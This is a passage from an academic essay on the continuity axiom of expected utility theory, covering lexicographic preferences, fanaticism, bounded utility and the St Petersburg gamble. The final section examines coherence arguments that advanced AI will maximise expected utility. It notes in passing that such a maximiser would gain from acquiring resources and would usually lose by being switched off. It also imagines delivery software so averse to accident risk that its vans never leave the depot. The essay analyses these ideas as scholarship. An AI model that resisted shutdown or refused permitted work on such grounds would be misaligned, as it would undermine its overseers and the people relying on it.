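The construction also works for longer lists of utilities. We use u₁ + w·u₂ + w²·u₃ and so on, with w small enough that the first utility on which two options differ determines which has the larger sum. A record involves finitely many outcomes, so by Hausner's theorem the construction covers every agent that violates only continuity. Any finite record of this kind that the other three axioms allow is therefore also consistent with continuity.

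### Claims about every probability

The claim that Alchian's chooser violates continuity means that they prefer one bar to the gamble at every probability of death above zero. Each refusal of the gamble confirms this preference at one probability and leaves infinitely many untested. A single acceptance would refute the claim for these three outcomes, but no finite number of acceptances can establish the axiom, because there are always other lotteries to test.

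Suppose someone's recorded choices fit expected utility theory perfectly, and none of them involved endless torture. An agent that first minimises the chance of endless torture and then maximises that person's expected utility could have made the same choices. The record gives us no reason to think the person is such an agent, but it doesn't rule it out.

Finding almost exactly where an agent's preference switches does not show that the preference is discontinuous. Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık (2022), in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology*, describe a lexicographic agent that prefers (½, 1) to (⅓, 0), and (⅓, 0) to (0, 1). Mixing the best and worst pairs in proportions t and 1 − t gives (t/2, 1). The agent prefers the middle pair when t is below ⅔ and the mixture when t is ⅔ or more, so it is never indifferent between them. If we start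 with the interval from 0 to 1 and halve it with each question, twenty questions locate the cutoff to within about one in a million. But an agent with continuous preferences and a small enough weight on the second number gives the same twenty answers, although it is indifferent at a point just below ⅔.

The proof assumed finite menus, and this assumption matters. Imagine a dial that an agent can set to any number x from 0 to ½. The setting x gives a chance x of two candy bars, a risk x² of death, and otherwise one bar. Let g be what an expected utility maximiser gains by getting a second bar, and L what it loses by dying instead of getting one. Compared with leaving the dial at zero, the setting x changes its expected utility by

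g·x − L·x²,

which is positive whenever x is between 0 and g/L. So every expected utility maximiser who prefers two bars to one turns the dial up a little, even if life matters a trillion times as much to them as a candy bar. Alchian's chooser leaves it at zero. That one choice, together with a preference for two bars over one, would reveal the violation. However, a real dial has a smallest step. If the step is one in a billion, anyone for whom g/L is smaller than that also leaves the dial at zero.

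### What measurement theorists say

A similar problem arises for length. To measure a wall with a short rod, we lay copies of the rod end to end until they span the wall. The Archimedean axiom for length requires that some finite number of copies always be enough. If a thousand copies fall short, more might be enough, so we never find a counterexample. We also can't confirm the axiom by checking every possible rod and wall. Narens (1974), in *Measurement without Archimedean Axioms*, concludes that we can't verify such axioms empirically, except in trivial cases.

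Narens also proves that the Archimedean axioms don't follow from the other axioms of measurement in any interesting case. Suppose we add to the other axioms for length the requirements that one copy of the rod falls short of the wall, that two copies do, that three do, and so on without end. Any finite number of these requirements can hold together, because the wall might be very long. By the compactness theorem of logic, if the sentences in every finite subset can be true together, so can the whole set. So some system satisfies the other axioms even though no finite number of copies reaches the end of the wall. The weighted sum does the reverse by replacing an infinite difference with a finite one that is large enough to fit the record.

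Utility can be measured in equal steps, much as length is measured with a rod. In *Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility*, Köbberling and Wakker (2003) consider sequences of outcomes in which each step up offsets the same fixed loss elsewhere, so the outcomes are equally spaced in utility. Their Archimedean axiom requires such a sequence to be finite if some outcome is at least as good as everything in it and another is at least as bad. An experimenter who has taken fifty steps without passing the better of those two outcomes has not refuted the axiom, since a later step might pass it.

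These axioms can still have testable consequences in combination with others. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, shows this with an example of a kind that Krantz and colleagues had discussed in the treatise *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). A person ranks triples of numbers, which might stand for amounts of three goods. A scientist observes that

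- the person is indifferent between (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0),
- the person is indifferent between (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and
- the person prefers (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0).

Suppose we could score each number separately and rank triples by their total scores. Let F and S be the scores for the first and second positions. The two indifferences imply

F(−1) + S(0) = F(0) + S(−1), and
F(1) + S(−1) = F(−1) + S(1).

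If we add the equations and cancel the common terms, we get F(1) + S(0) = F(0) + S(1). The person should then be indifferent between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), but they prefer the first, so no such scores exist.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved that such scores exist if all three positions matter, the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and the preference between two triples doesn't depend on positions where they agree. The observations don't contradict any one of these conditions on its own. But if the scientist is confident of the other conditions, a few answers are enough to show that continuity fails.

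Wakker traces the problem to solvability, the requirement that we can adjust one option until it is exactly as good as another. Ghosh and colleagues quote Köbberling and Wakker's later remark that solvability is the main empirical meaning of continuity in this setting. Wakker cites a result from *On the empirical status of axioms in theories of fundamental measurement* (Fagot, Adams and Robinson, 1970) to argue that the Archimedean axiom captures at least part of the non-empirical content of continuity. This depends on the other axioms, since Wakker mentions an example by Narens in which an Archimedean axiom adds empirical content.

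If an agent satisfies the full independence axiom, no finite record of its choices between lotteries can count against continuity, because independence already excludes every finite record that expected utility theory excludes. Herstein and Milnor's weaker axiom concerns only even mixtures of equally good lotteries. An agent that is never indifferent between two different lotteries satisfies it trivially, and could still choose as the gambler in Allais's problem does. Herstein and Milnor's axioms together rule those choices out, so an agent of this kind that made them would violate mixture continuity. Two observed choices would therefore count against continuity, if we were sure that the agent satisfied the other axioms.

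A 1941 theorem by the mathematician Samuel Eilenberg has a similar consequence. As Uyanik and Khan explain, it implies that continuous preferences over a connected set are transitive if the agent strictly prefers one of any two different options. So if the coffee drinker with cyclic preferences also strictly prefers one of any two different amounts of sugar, however close, the three choices in the cycle show that their preferences are discontinuous.

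In all these cases, the observations refute only a combination of axioms. Someone who wants to keep continuity can give up one of the others instead.

### Probabilities too small to tell apart

People may also be unable to distinguish the probabilities at which a violation would appear. In the blog post *On the Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem, Part 1*, MacIver (2013) considers a choice between a sandwich and a gamble that either yields a kitten or destroys the world. MacIver would take the gamble if the chance of destruction were "functionally indistinct from 0", and would otherwise take the sandwich. MacIver doubts that any tiny probability would make the two equally good. Even if one did, it would be too small to estimate or work with.

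It isn't obvious whether this violates continuity. If we describe the gamble by its actual probabilities, MacIver accepts some risk of destroying the world for a kitten, as the axiom requires. But MacIver might accept the gamble only because the risk seems to be zero. In that case, limited precision makes a discontinuous preference look continuous.

An agent can know that a risk is positive without being able to detect it by experience. It would take about three trillion trials without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that a risk was below one in a trillion. But anyone can produce such a risk by tossing a coin forty times and arranging for an accident if every toss lands heads. With a fair coin, the probability is about one in 1.1 trillion. If the coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the probability is about 2.2 times as large, but it is above zero in both cases. Someone who refused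 this risk because they understood the coin would be responding to a probability they could never have measured.

Measurement theorists can allow for imprecision. In *Elements of a Theory of Inexact Measurement*, Adams drops the assumption that we can observe when two quantities are equal, but still assumes we can observe when one is greater. If we apply this to risk, we can observe an agent choosing the safer option but not an exact tie in safety. We would then have to rely on ties we know about for other reasons, as with the two life insurance policies.

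Suppes (2006), in *Transitive indistinguishability and approximate measurement with standard finite ratio scale representations*, counts two objects as equal in weight if both fall in the same smallest interval of the scale, say between 1.9 and 2.0 grams. An agent that classified risks this way would put the smallest risks in the same interval as zero. It would therefore have no separate attitude to the risks that matter for continuity.

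Preferences can also be indeterminate even when probabilities are clear. Someone might definitely want a second candy bar at no risk and definitely refuse it at a one-in-a-million risk of death, yet have no settled view about a risk of 10⁻²⁰. They could form one by accepting risks below some cutoff or by refusing every risk, and their present attitudes may favour neither option. This person violates completeness, and it would be premature to say they treat death as infinitely bad.

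### How continuity helps us recognise indifference

Bauch shows that with three outcomes and independence, a single case of indifference between different lotteries establishes continuity. This would give us another test if choices revealed indifference, but when an agent picks one of two lotteries, we can't tell whether it prefers that lottery or merely had to pick something.

In *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, Danan (2006) illustrates why it matters whether a choice expresses preference or indifference. A planner must choose between two policies that affect two people. The first person prefers policy A, while the second is indifferent but happens to pick policy B. If the planner takes both choices to express preferences, the two people seem to disagree, even though A is better for the first and no worse for the second.

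Savage suggested using small payments to distinguish indifference from preference. If you are indifferent between two options, any bonus for the one you didn't pick should change your choice. If you prefer the option you picked, a small enough bonus won't. Danan turns this into a theorem. Suppose an agent always chooses an option it strictly prefers, its preferences are continuous, and there is always a slightly better option nearby. Then its complete choice behaviour determines what it prefers and where it is indifferent.

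The test depends on continuity. In Danan's example, an agent chooses the bundle with the larger total quantity of two goods and breaks ties by the quantity of the first good. The agent might care about both the total and the first good, it might care only about the total and use the first good as an arbitrary tie-breaker, or it might be indifferent between all bundles. Only the second interpretation makes its preferences continuous and ensures that every bundle has a slightly better one nearby, so the theorem selects that interpretation.

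But the car buyer who uses colour only to break ties in price will switch from red to blue for any discount, so Savage's test classifies them as indifferent to colour even though they prefer red. We can't use this test to discover whether someone has discontinuous preferences, because it assumes that they don't. Nor can it establish the indifference that Bauch's result needs. Even for someone with continuous preferences, a finite series of bonuses can reveal a preference but not exact indifference, since a bonus smaller than any tried might have failed to change the choice.

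### Does it matter that the axiom is untestable?

We could conclude that continuity is not a norm of behaviour. People make finitely many choices in a lifetime, and can distinguish only finitely many options on each menu. So Alchian's chooser can go through life behaving exactly as some expected utility maximiser would. If a norm of behaviour must be one that behaviour could violate, it's hard to see how the chooser violates one. Transitivity is different, because three choices can reveal a cycle.

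This argument is sound if rationality concerns only the choices people actually make. But we can identify an ordinary agent who matches all the chooser's actual choices only after we know which offers came up. If we pick the ordinary agent first, there is always some offer on which the two would choose differently. The chooser is disposed to refuse the gamble however small the risk, and no expected utility maximiser who prefers two bars to one has that disposition. A person can have such a disposition even if no offer ever tests it, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

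On this view, choices are only one source of evidence about preferences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) describe a modest position on which decision theory's quantities are theoretical notions derived from everyday ones like confidence and desire, and psychologists would have to make them more precise. If so, how people deliberate can also be evidence. Suppose two people refuse a gamble with a one-in-a-million risk of death. One asks how large the risk is and weighs it against the prize, while the other stops listening after hearing that there is a risk. They make the same choice, but we have some reason to think that only the second would still refuse if the risk were one in a trillion. This evidence is fallible, since people who say they would accept no risk at all may not have imagined risks that small.

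If the other axioms hold, assuming continuity is harmless for summarising a finite set of choices over lotteries, but not for predicting new choices. The more common conclusion, that the assumption is harmless in general, is therefore too broad. Suppose an economist fits an expected utility model to the survival-first agent's choices and reports that the agent values its life at $2 billion. That figure mostly reflects how small a risk the economist tested. A company that relied on it would wrongly expect the agent to accept a one-in-a-trillion risk of death for a dollar.

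Both conclusions also assume that we learn about preferences only by watching choices, but some objectives are written down. An investment fund's mandate might require its managers to follow the same rule as Chipman's investor, who puts avoiding ruin before expected wealth. A computer program might compare two options by risk, and by money only if the risks are equal. Anyone who reads the mandate or the program can see that the rule applies at every probability, without having to offer any gambles.

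One might object that a real program can't follow such a rule at every probability. The 64-bit format mentioned in the previous section can't store a positive number smaller than about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴ or any number larger than about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. If a program compares two stored numbers in order of priority, multiplying the second by any positive weight below 10⁻⁶³² and adding it to the first reproduces every comparison the program could make. In that sense, even its complete behaviour fits an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

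But this weight depends on the number format, not on the objective. If we run the same program with more digits, it can represent smaller risks and will still put safety first when it faces them, whereas an ordinary agent with the old weight would accept some of them for money. We can predict which of these will happen from the written rule, but not from the old program's choices.

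## What does continuity imply when stakes are unbounded or infinite?

An expected utility maximiser can match any finite set of the survival-first agent's choices if it values survival highly enough. So an agent can satisfy continuity and still give up a great deal for a tiny chance of a large prize. If there is no limit to how valuable outcomes can be, it may do this however small the chance, provided the prize is large enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Fanaticism resembles discontinuity, but an agent can have either without the other.

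### A prize for every chance, or one prize for all

*Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that will almost certainly kill you at once but has a tiny chance of giving you an extremely long, happy life. Suppose you expect to live another 50 years and value every year equally. If the potion has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you a trillion years, you should drink it, because the gamble is worth 1,000 expected years. If the chance is one in a trillion, the gamble is worth only one expected year, and you should refuse. But if the prize then rises to 100 trillion years, you should drink it.

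Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as the claim that there is always such a prize:

for every modest good v and every probability p above 0, there is a finite prize V such that a chance p of V is better than v for certain.

The dying patient, who would give up a legacy for any chance of a cure, has a single prize that is good enough at every probability:

for some good v, there is a prize V such that, for every probability p above 0, a chance p of V is better than v for certain.

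The potion drinker satisfies continuity because, for any particular lifespan, some chance of it is too small to be worth giving up 50 certain years. For a trillion years, any chance below one in 20 billion is too small.

In his wager, the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that we should bet on God's existence because even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything we could gain in a finite life. Someone who accepts this prefers heaven to another 50 years of life, and those 50 years to dying now. But they also prefer any chance of heaven, however small, to the 50 years, even if they would otherwise die now. This violates continuity. Beckstead and Thomas call this preference infinity obsession. Gustafsson calls it fanatical to pay any finite amount for any chance of survival, but that describes preferences like Pascal's, not the potion drinker's.

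We can't represent Pascal's preferences by giving heaven infinite utility and taking averages as usual. A millionth of infinity is still infinity, so a one-in-a-million chance of heaven would be as good as heaven for certain. Lexicographic expected utility avoids this problem if the first utility is 1 for heaven and 0 for everything else.

### When some outcome is infinitely good

Beckstead and Thomas show that the potion drinker's fanaticism turns into Pascal's if heaven is possible. Because the drinker is fanatical, for any chance p and any finite number of years, there is some longer but finite life such that a chance p of it is better than those years for certain. Heaven is better than that life, so a chance p of heaven is also better than those years for certain. This holds for every p, so continuity fails.

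An agent that satisfies all four axioms and thinks heaven is better than any finite life must therefore avoid fanaticism about finite lives. It gives heaven a finite utility and every finite life a lower one. Suppose dying now has utility 0, 50 more years has utility 1 and heaven has utility one million. Then every finite life has a utility below one million, so extra years must eventually add almost nothing. The agent also rejects Pascal's wager if it means giving up the 50 years for a chance of heaven below one in a million.

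So continuity affects how an agent can value outcomes, as well as their attitude to tiny chances. Someone might think that the billionth happy year is as good as the first, that heaven is better than any finite number of happy years, and that we should weigh each outcome in proportion to its probability. Together these views violate continuity, even though they seem compatible. To satisfy the axiom, this person would have to give up one of them.

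Beckstead and Thomas also give an example that makes continuity attractive. Our distant descendants are almost certain that nobody can create infinite value, and they are right. They can spend their resources on building an extremely good but finite utopia or on researching ways to achieve infinite value. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on research until they are completely certain that it will fail, which may never happen. If their preferences are continuous, they will stop once the chance of success is low enough. Giving up a whole civilisation's happiness for this research seems worse than refusing a candy bar. But someone who thinks the prize is infinitely better can still reply that the research is worth it.

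### Four theories

| Theory | Continuous? | Fanatical? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, bounded | Yes | No |
| Expected utility, unbounded | Yes, for lotteries with finitely many outcomes | Yes |
| Lexicographic expected utility | No | Yes, about its top goal |
| Ignoring probabilities below a threshold | No | No |

If utilities range from 0 to 100, a chance below 1 in 100 of any prize is worse than a sure utility of 1. If utilities have no upper limit, a chance p of a prize, however small p is, is better than a sure utility of 1 when the prize's utility is above 1/p. The dying patient, whose preferences fit lexicographic expected utility, is fanatical about survival.

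The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities in a letter of 1714. Suppose an agent ignores any chance below one in a million and otherwise maximises expected money. Let A be a chance of exactly one in a million of winning $1 billion, B be $1 for certain, and C be nothing. The agent values A at $1,000, so A ≻ B ≻ C. Now mix A with C. If the agent gets A with probability q and nothing otherwise, its chance of winning $1 billion is

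q × 1/1,000,000,

which is below the threshold for every q below 1. The agent therefore treats every such mixture as worthless and prefers the $1, so continuity fails.

This agent also violates independence, because it prefers A to B but prefers an even chance of B to an even chance of A. The money pump that works on the gambler in Allais's problem therefore works on this agent too, but no such pump works on an agent that violates only continuity.

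Beckstead and Thomas raise a more basic problem. Suppose you have an even chance of ten happy years. We can count this as one outcome with a probability of one half, or as a huge number of slightly different lives, each with a probability below the threshold. If the agent ignores all of these lives, it will see no reason to want the ten years. They suggest considering the probability of doing at least as well, or at least as badly, as each outcome. The agent then ignores only the extreme ends of the range, except to break ties.

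This version, called tail discounting, doesn't depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. But near the threshold, a tiny difference in probability can outweigh any difference in value. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. And if value has no upper limit, a large enough good with a probability just above the threshold can outweigh any sure good. The rule is therefore unlikely to satisfy someone who objects to gambling everything on a chance of 1 in 100,000, if it permits the gamble at 1.1 in 100,000.

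### Topological continuity requires bounded utility

Unbounded utility is compatible with the strict version of continuity for finite lotteries, but not with topological continuity. Let Lₙ be a lottery that gives an outcome of utility n with probability 1/n, and an outcome of utility 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is

(1/n) × n = 1

for every n. As n grows, the probability of getting utility 0 approaches 1, so the lotteries approach utility 0 for certain. Every Lₙ is as good as an outcome B with utility 1, but their limit is worse than B. The set of lotteries at least as good as B therefore leaves out one of its limits, which topological continuity doesn't allow.

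The argument fails if utility is bounded. If no utility is above 100, a prize with probability 1/n adds at most 100/n to a lottery's expected utility, which approaches 0 as n grows. If utility also has a lower bound, small changes in the probabilities always make small changes in expected utility, so topological continuity holds.

The strict version doesn't lead to this result because it applies to each prize separately. If B is better than nothing, the strict version requires that some small enough chance of any given prize be worse than B, but that chance can shrink as the prize grows. Topological continuity requires a single chance that is small enough for every prize, and a fanatic denies that there is one. So an argument against fanaticism can support topological continuity, but accepting the strict version doesn't require such an argument.

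### Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally. She has a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The ticket pays $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 if it comes on the third, and so on. A ticket that paid only if heads came within the first n tosses would have an expected payoff of n dollars, because each toss adds one dollar (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on). Lin's ticket is better than every such limited ticket, so she prefers it to any finite sum of money, even though it can only pay a finite sum.

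Lin's preferences now violate even the strict version of continuity. Take any chance p of getting the ticket and any sum x. If we cut the gamble off after more than x/p tosses, a chance p of the shortened gamble is already worth more than x. So any chance of the full ticket is better than any finite sum. Beckstead and Thomas trace this point about unbounded utility to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1965. A defender of continuity must therefore accept bounded utility or explain why the axiom should apply only to lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

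Lotteries like this also let an exploiter take money from Lin. Suppose she holds ticket A, and a stranger with ticket B, for a separate St Petersburg gamble, is on his way to see her. She can pay $50 to avoid him. If they meet, he will tell her what A pays and offer her B in exchange for A and $100. She foresees that she would accept, because whatever A pays will be finite, and she would rather have B, even at a cost of $100. But before she learns what A pays, the two tickets are equally good, so she would rather pay $50 and keep A than pay $100 and end up with B. She therefore pays the $50, although she could have met the stranger, turned down the trade and kept A for free.

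Lin's loss requires only two choices. *Trust in Bayes* summarises an earlier argument by the philosopher Vann McGee that an exploiter can make anyone with unbounded utility lose for certain. But as Russell and Isaacs explain, the agent in McGee's puzzle has infinitely many strategies, each worse than some other. It is hard to blame someone for choosing a strategy they could improve on when they could improve on every strategy. Lin has no such excuse, because she could have followed a good strategy by meeting the stranger and keeping her ticket.

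Gustafsson adds a principle about infinite lotteries that also excludes preferences like Lin's. If we replace every part of a lottery with something at least as good, the result must be at least as good, even if the lottery has infinitely many parts. Suppose an improved ticket pays $3 instead of $2 when the first toss lands heads. By independence, it is better than an ordinary ticket. But Lin would prefer an ordinary ticket to any sum that the improved one can pay. If we replace each of those sums with an ordinary ticket, the result is an ordinary ticket, which by the principle must be at least as good as the improved one, contradicting the conclusion that the improved ticket is better.

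These arguments count against unbounded utility, not against infinite differences in value. Russell and Isaacs say that Lin violates the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose you are about to learn which of several, perhaps infinitely many, possibilities is true, each with positive probability. If you would find B at least as good as A whichever one you learned, the principle requires you to find B at least as good now. Lin violates it because she would prefer B whatever she learned about A, and A whatever she learned about B.

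The survival-first agent can satisfy this principle if we limit the utility of money. The argument that it avoids a sure loss in a finite series of offers then also applies to infinitely many possibilities. The agent therefore avoids Lin's mistake while still treating survival as infinitely more important than money. The threat of a sure loss is a reason to reject Lin's continuous preferences over finite lotteries, but not this agent's discontinuous ones.

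### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas argue that we can't reject fanaticism without accepting serious drawbacks. Suppose you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. Each further trade multiplies the number of years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Every trade seems like an improvement, but after 50,000 trades you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any more life.

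If a large enough prize can always outweigh a small loss of probability, we can reduce the probability from 1 to any level above 0 in finitely many steps. By transitivity, the last lottery is better than the sure year we started with, so we must accept fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. To avoid it, we must either give up transitivity or accept timidity, which means that at some point no prize can make up for a slight loss of probability. The argument doesn't use continuity or independence, so we can't avoid the trilemma by rejecting either of them.

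Different agents stop trading at different points. For the bounded agent in the table, let the utility of y years be y/(y + 1,000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it.

| Agent | Number of trades it accepts |
|---|---|
| Follows Stochastic Leximin | None |
| Maximises bounded expected utility | 6 |
| Ignores chances below one in a million | 13,808 |
| Values every year equally | All of them |

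The bounded agent stops with a 99.4 per cent chance of living a million years, a life with a utility of about 0.999001. The next trade would multiply the probability by 0.999, and even a utility of 1 wouldn't make up for this, so the agent would refuse however many years the devil offered. The agent with the threshold continues until it has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of living, so its rule hardly protects it from the kind of gamble the rule was meant to prevent.

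The bounded agent's caution also leads to strange choices when no probability is small. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a fair coin decides between a long, happy life and an hour of misery. The agent can extend the happy life from 10¹⁰ years to 10⁸⁰ years by accepting one extra second of misery on tails. The extra years would add only about a ten-millionth to its utility. If the extra second of misery would lower its utility by more than that, the agent turns down the extra years.

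### Wilkinson's and Kowalczyk's defences of fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it, at least when comparing moral value. In one example, you can donate $2,000 either to a malaria charity, which would certainly save one life with it, or to research that has a tiny chance of enabling infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Fanaticism implies that you should fund the research, since even a large enough finite number of lives would justify it.

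In Wilkinson's example, you reject this and prefer a sure modest good to a tiny chance of any amount of value, however large. You are also very uncertain how much good and bad the people of the ancient Indus Valley experienced. Your choice can't affect them, but their lives are part of the total value of the world. Wilkinson shows that if this uncertainty is spread widely enough, the risky option gives you at least as high a chance as the safe option of reaching any given total, and a higher chance of reaching some, so it seems you should take it. Yet if you think a known amount of past value shouldn't affect your choice, you would prefer the safe option again after learning what happened in the Indus Valley, whatever you learned.

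This is an odd position, but Lin is in a similar one, since she knows before she meets the stranger that whatever she learns about her ticket will make her want to exchange it. So a fanatic can't easily use this kind of inconsistency as an objection to everyone else. An agent with bounded utility avoids the inconsistency, because learning that the past was very good or very bad can change how much it values further benefits. Wilkinson objects that what we should do now can't depend on ancient history. This objection has some force if the agent is trying to make the world better, but less if it is choosing for itself, because someone who has already had a long and happy life may reasonably be less willing to take risks for a longer one.

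Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, gives an argument that applies only to rescues. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. You are certain to reach the small island if you head there, but you have only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one. Suppose each of the five is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If you go there, each has a 1/5 chance of being saved. If you head for the large island, each has a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance, which is higher, so heading for the large island is better for everyone. Kowalczyk then argues that it doesn't matter who is on which island, so heading for the large island must also be better when we know where everyone is.

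By the same reasoning, if n people are on the small island and m are on the large one, heading for the large island with a chance p of reaching it is better whenever p × m is greater than n. So a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving two trillion people is better than saving one person for certain. Anyone who resists this by putting a limit on the value of saving lives, or by ignoring small probabilities when deciding what is best overall, has to deny that it is better to give everyone a higher chance of survival. Kowalczyk points out that no one on the islands could plausibly ignore their own chance of being saved, and compares the problem with cases that Petra Kosonen has discussed.

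The argument doesn't require continuity. Kowalczyk shows that its premises are compatible with a view that puts the welfare of the worst off strictly before everyone else's. However, the premises conflict if infinitely many people are in danger. Kowalczyk describes two rescue plans. In every possible situation, one plan saves as many people as the other, so they seem equally good. But one gives every person a higher chance of survival, so it also seems better. As in Lin's case, the number of people each plan can save has no upper limit, and the expected number is infinite. A defender of fanaticism has to restrict at least one premise to finite cases.

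### Does dislike of fanaticism support continuity?

Many people would refuse both the potion and Pascal's wager, but continuity excludes only Pascal's preferences. Together with Scale Independence, another principle that Wilkinson defends, continuity even implies fanaticism. According to Scale Independence, if one lottery is at least as good as another, it must remain so when we multiply all the values in both by the same positive number.

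Suppose 2 units of value are better than 1, and 1 is better than nothing. By continuity, some chance below 1 of getting 2 units is better than 1 unit for certain. Suppose a 90 per cent chance is enough. By Scale Independence, a 90 per cent chance of 4 units is then better than 2 units for certain. By independence, this preference remains if we replace each option with a 90 per cent chance of that option and nothing otherwise. An 81 per cent chance of 4 units is therefore better than a 90 per cent chance of 2 units, which is better than 1 unit for certain. After 132 such steps, a chance below one in a million of 2¹³² units is better than 1 unit for certain. We can continue until the chance is as small as we like, so fanaticism follows.

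To avoid this conclusion, we can either reject Scale Independence and accept bounded utility, or reject continuity. Someone who is certain that value has no upper limit and that the scale shouldn't matter might reject continuity because they dislike fanaticism. They can do so without giving up independence, since Stochastic Leximin violates continuity but satisfies independence. An agent that follows it refuses the potion, Pascal's wager and all the devil's trades, because each adds a risk of the worst outcome.

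A more general rejection of fanaticism does imply continuity. Suppose that, whenever B is better than C, there is some chance so small that a gamble giving that chance of a prize, and C otherwise, is never better than B, however good the prize. Then no prize is worth giving up B for at every chance of winning it, which excludes preferences like the dying patient's. To exclude Alchian's chooser as well, we need a similar claim about disasters: whenever A is better than B, there is some chance so small that a gamble giving that chance of a disaster, and A otherwise, is never worse than B, however bad the disaster. Russell's definition of fanaticism in *On two arguments for fanaticism* covers both good and bad outcomes, so rejecting fanaticism on both sides would support this claim too.

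But people who refuse the potion don't have to accept the claim about disasters. They may dislike giving up something good for a tiny chance of something better, and still think it reasonable to refuse a tiny risk of death. The chooser certainly rejects the claim. The claim is also stronger than continuity requires, because it says that one chance is small enough for every disaster, while continuity allows the chance to shrink as the disaster gets worse.

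We also can't be sure how much weight our dislike of fanaticism deserves. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people treated a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm from an operation as no worse than no risk. If we ignore risks that large, our reactions to a chance of one in a trillion may be unreliable. Kowalczyk explains the dislike more sympathetically. Suppose an expert tells you that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 expected lives. If that probability is off by just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true figure could be as low as 0.25 or as high as 2.25. You could reasonably hesitate even if fanaticism were true, because you couldn't tell whether the donation was better than saving one life for certain. Neither explanation gives a reason to think an infinite difference in value is irrational.

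Bounded utility also makes an agent more like Alchian's chooser, who violates continuity by refusing to risk death for a second candy bar, however small the risk. The bounded agent satisfies continuity, but it still refuses to reduce its chance of a million years by a tenth of a per cent, however large the prize. Someone who accepts this refusal to avoid fanaticism therefore needs a separate reason to call the chooser's refusal irrational.

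## Do arguments that advanced AI will maximise expected utility survive without continuity?

Some researchers use the axioms of expected utility theory to predict how advanced AI systems will behave, as well as to say how agents ought to choose. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early argument of this kind in 2007, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it.

1. A sufficiently capable AI system will not let others exploit it.
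2. Others can exploit any agent that doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility.
3. So a sufficiently capable AI system will act as if it maximised expected utility.

The conclusion is only about what the system does, so it can be true of a system that doesn't calculate utilities. People care about it because it seems to let us predict something about systems nobody has built yet. For example, whatever a maximiser's goal is, more resources will usually help it achieve that goal, and being switched off usually won't.

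### The missing theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem supports the second premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem identify which preferences an expected utility can represent, but they aren't about exploitation. Dutch book arguments are about exploitation, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities. Thornley replied that Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity, and that the 1987 argument Omohundro simplified assumes every axiom except independence.

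The complete class theorem comes closest. Suppose an agent has a policy for acting on what it observes. According to the theorem, the policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances if and only if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But the proof begins by assigning each policy a real-valued utility in each circumstance. EJT points out that we can't do this for an agent with incomplete preferences. We can't do it for the survival-first agent either, because no single real-valued utility represents its preferences, even though they are complete.

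The survival-first agent is also a counterexample to the second premise, since no finite series of offers can make it choose a sure loss. An AI system with the same preferences could therefore be arbitrarily capable and still violate continuity.

Critics of the argument have considered three ways to repair it. We could claim that capable systems will avoid quasi-exploitation as well as sure losses. We could drop continuity and see what the other three axioms predict. Or we could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption.

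### Would a capable system avoid quasi-exploitation?

Suppose developers build a system to promote wellbeing, and it treats suffering as bad in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might then treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and give up a fixed amount of something else it values for any reduction in the chance of that suffering, however small. The system has applied a simple rule to an extreme case, and nothing about it suggests that it is incompetent.

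The system also isn't easy to exploit. Suppose a stranger asks it for £100 and promises to lower the chance of infinite suffering by one in a billion. The system assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the stranger telling the truth, so the expected reduction in risk from paying is 10⁻¹⁵. If it can instead spend the £100 on research that lowers the risk by 10⁻¹², it will refuse.

Because the system can use money to advance its top goal, spending £100 means giving up what that money could otherwise have done for the goal. The system will refuse any offer that does less for the goal than its best alternative, so it has a cutoff much like an ordinary maximiser's. Its preferences between final outcomes still violate continuity, but someone could quasi-exploit it only by finding money that it had no better way of using to lower the risk.

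Competition might still remove some discontinuous preferences. If a delivery company's software would not accept any increase in accident risk for the sake of speed, its vans might never leave the depot, and the company would replace it. But the company would do so because the software's preferences differ from the owners', not because the software fails to satisfy its own preferences. Owners who want to give some goal absolute priority would have no reason to replace a system that does so.

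### What the other three axioms still predict

By Hausner's theorem, a system that satisfies the other three axioms maximises lexicographic expected utility. The system will therefore do anything that every maximiser of its top utility would do in the same situation.

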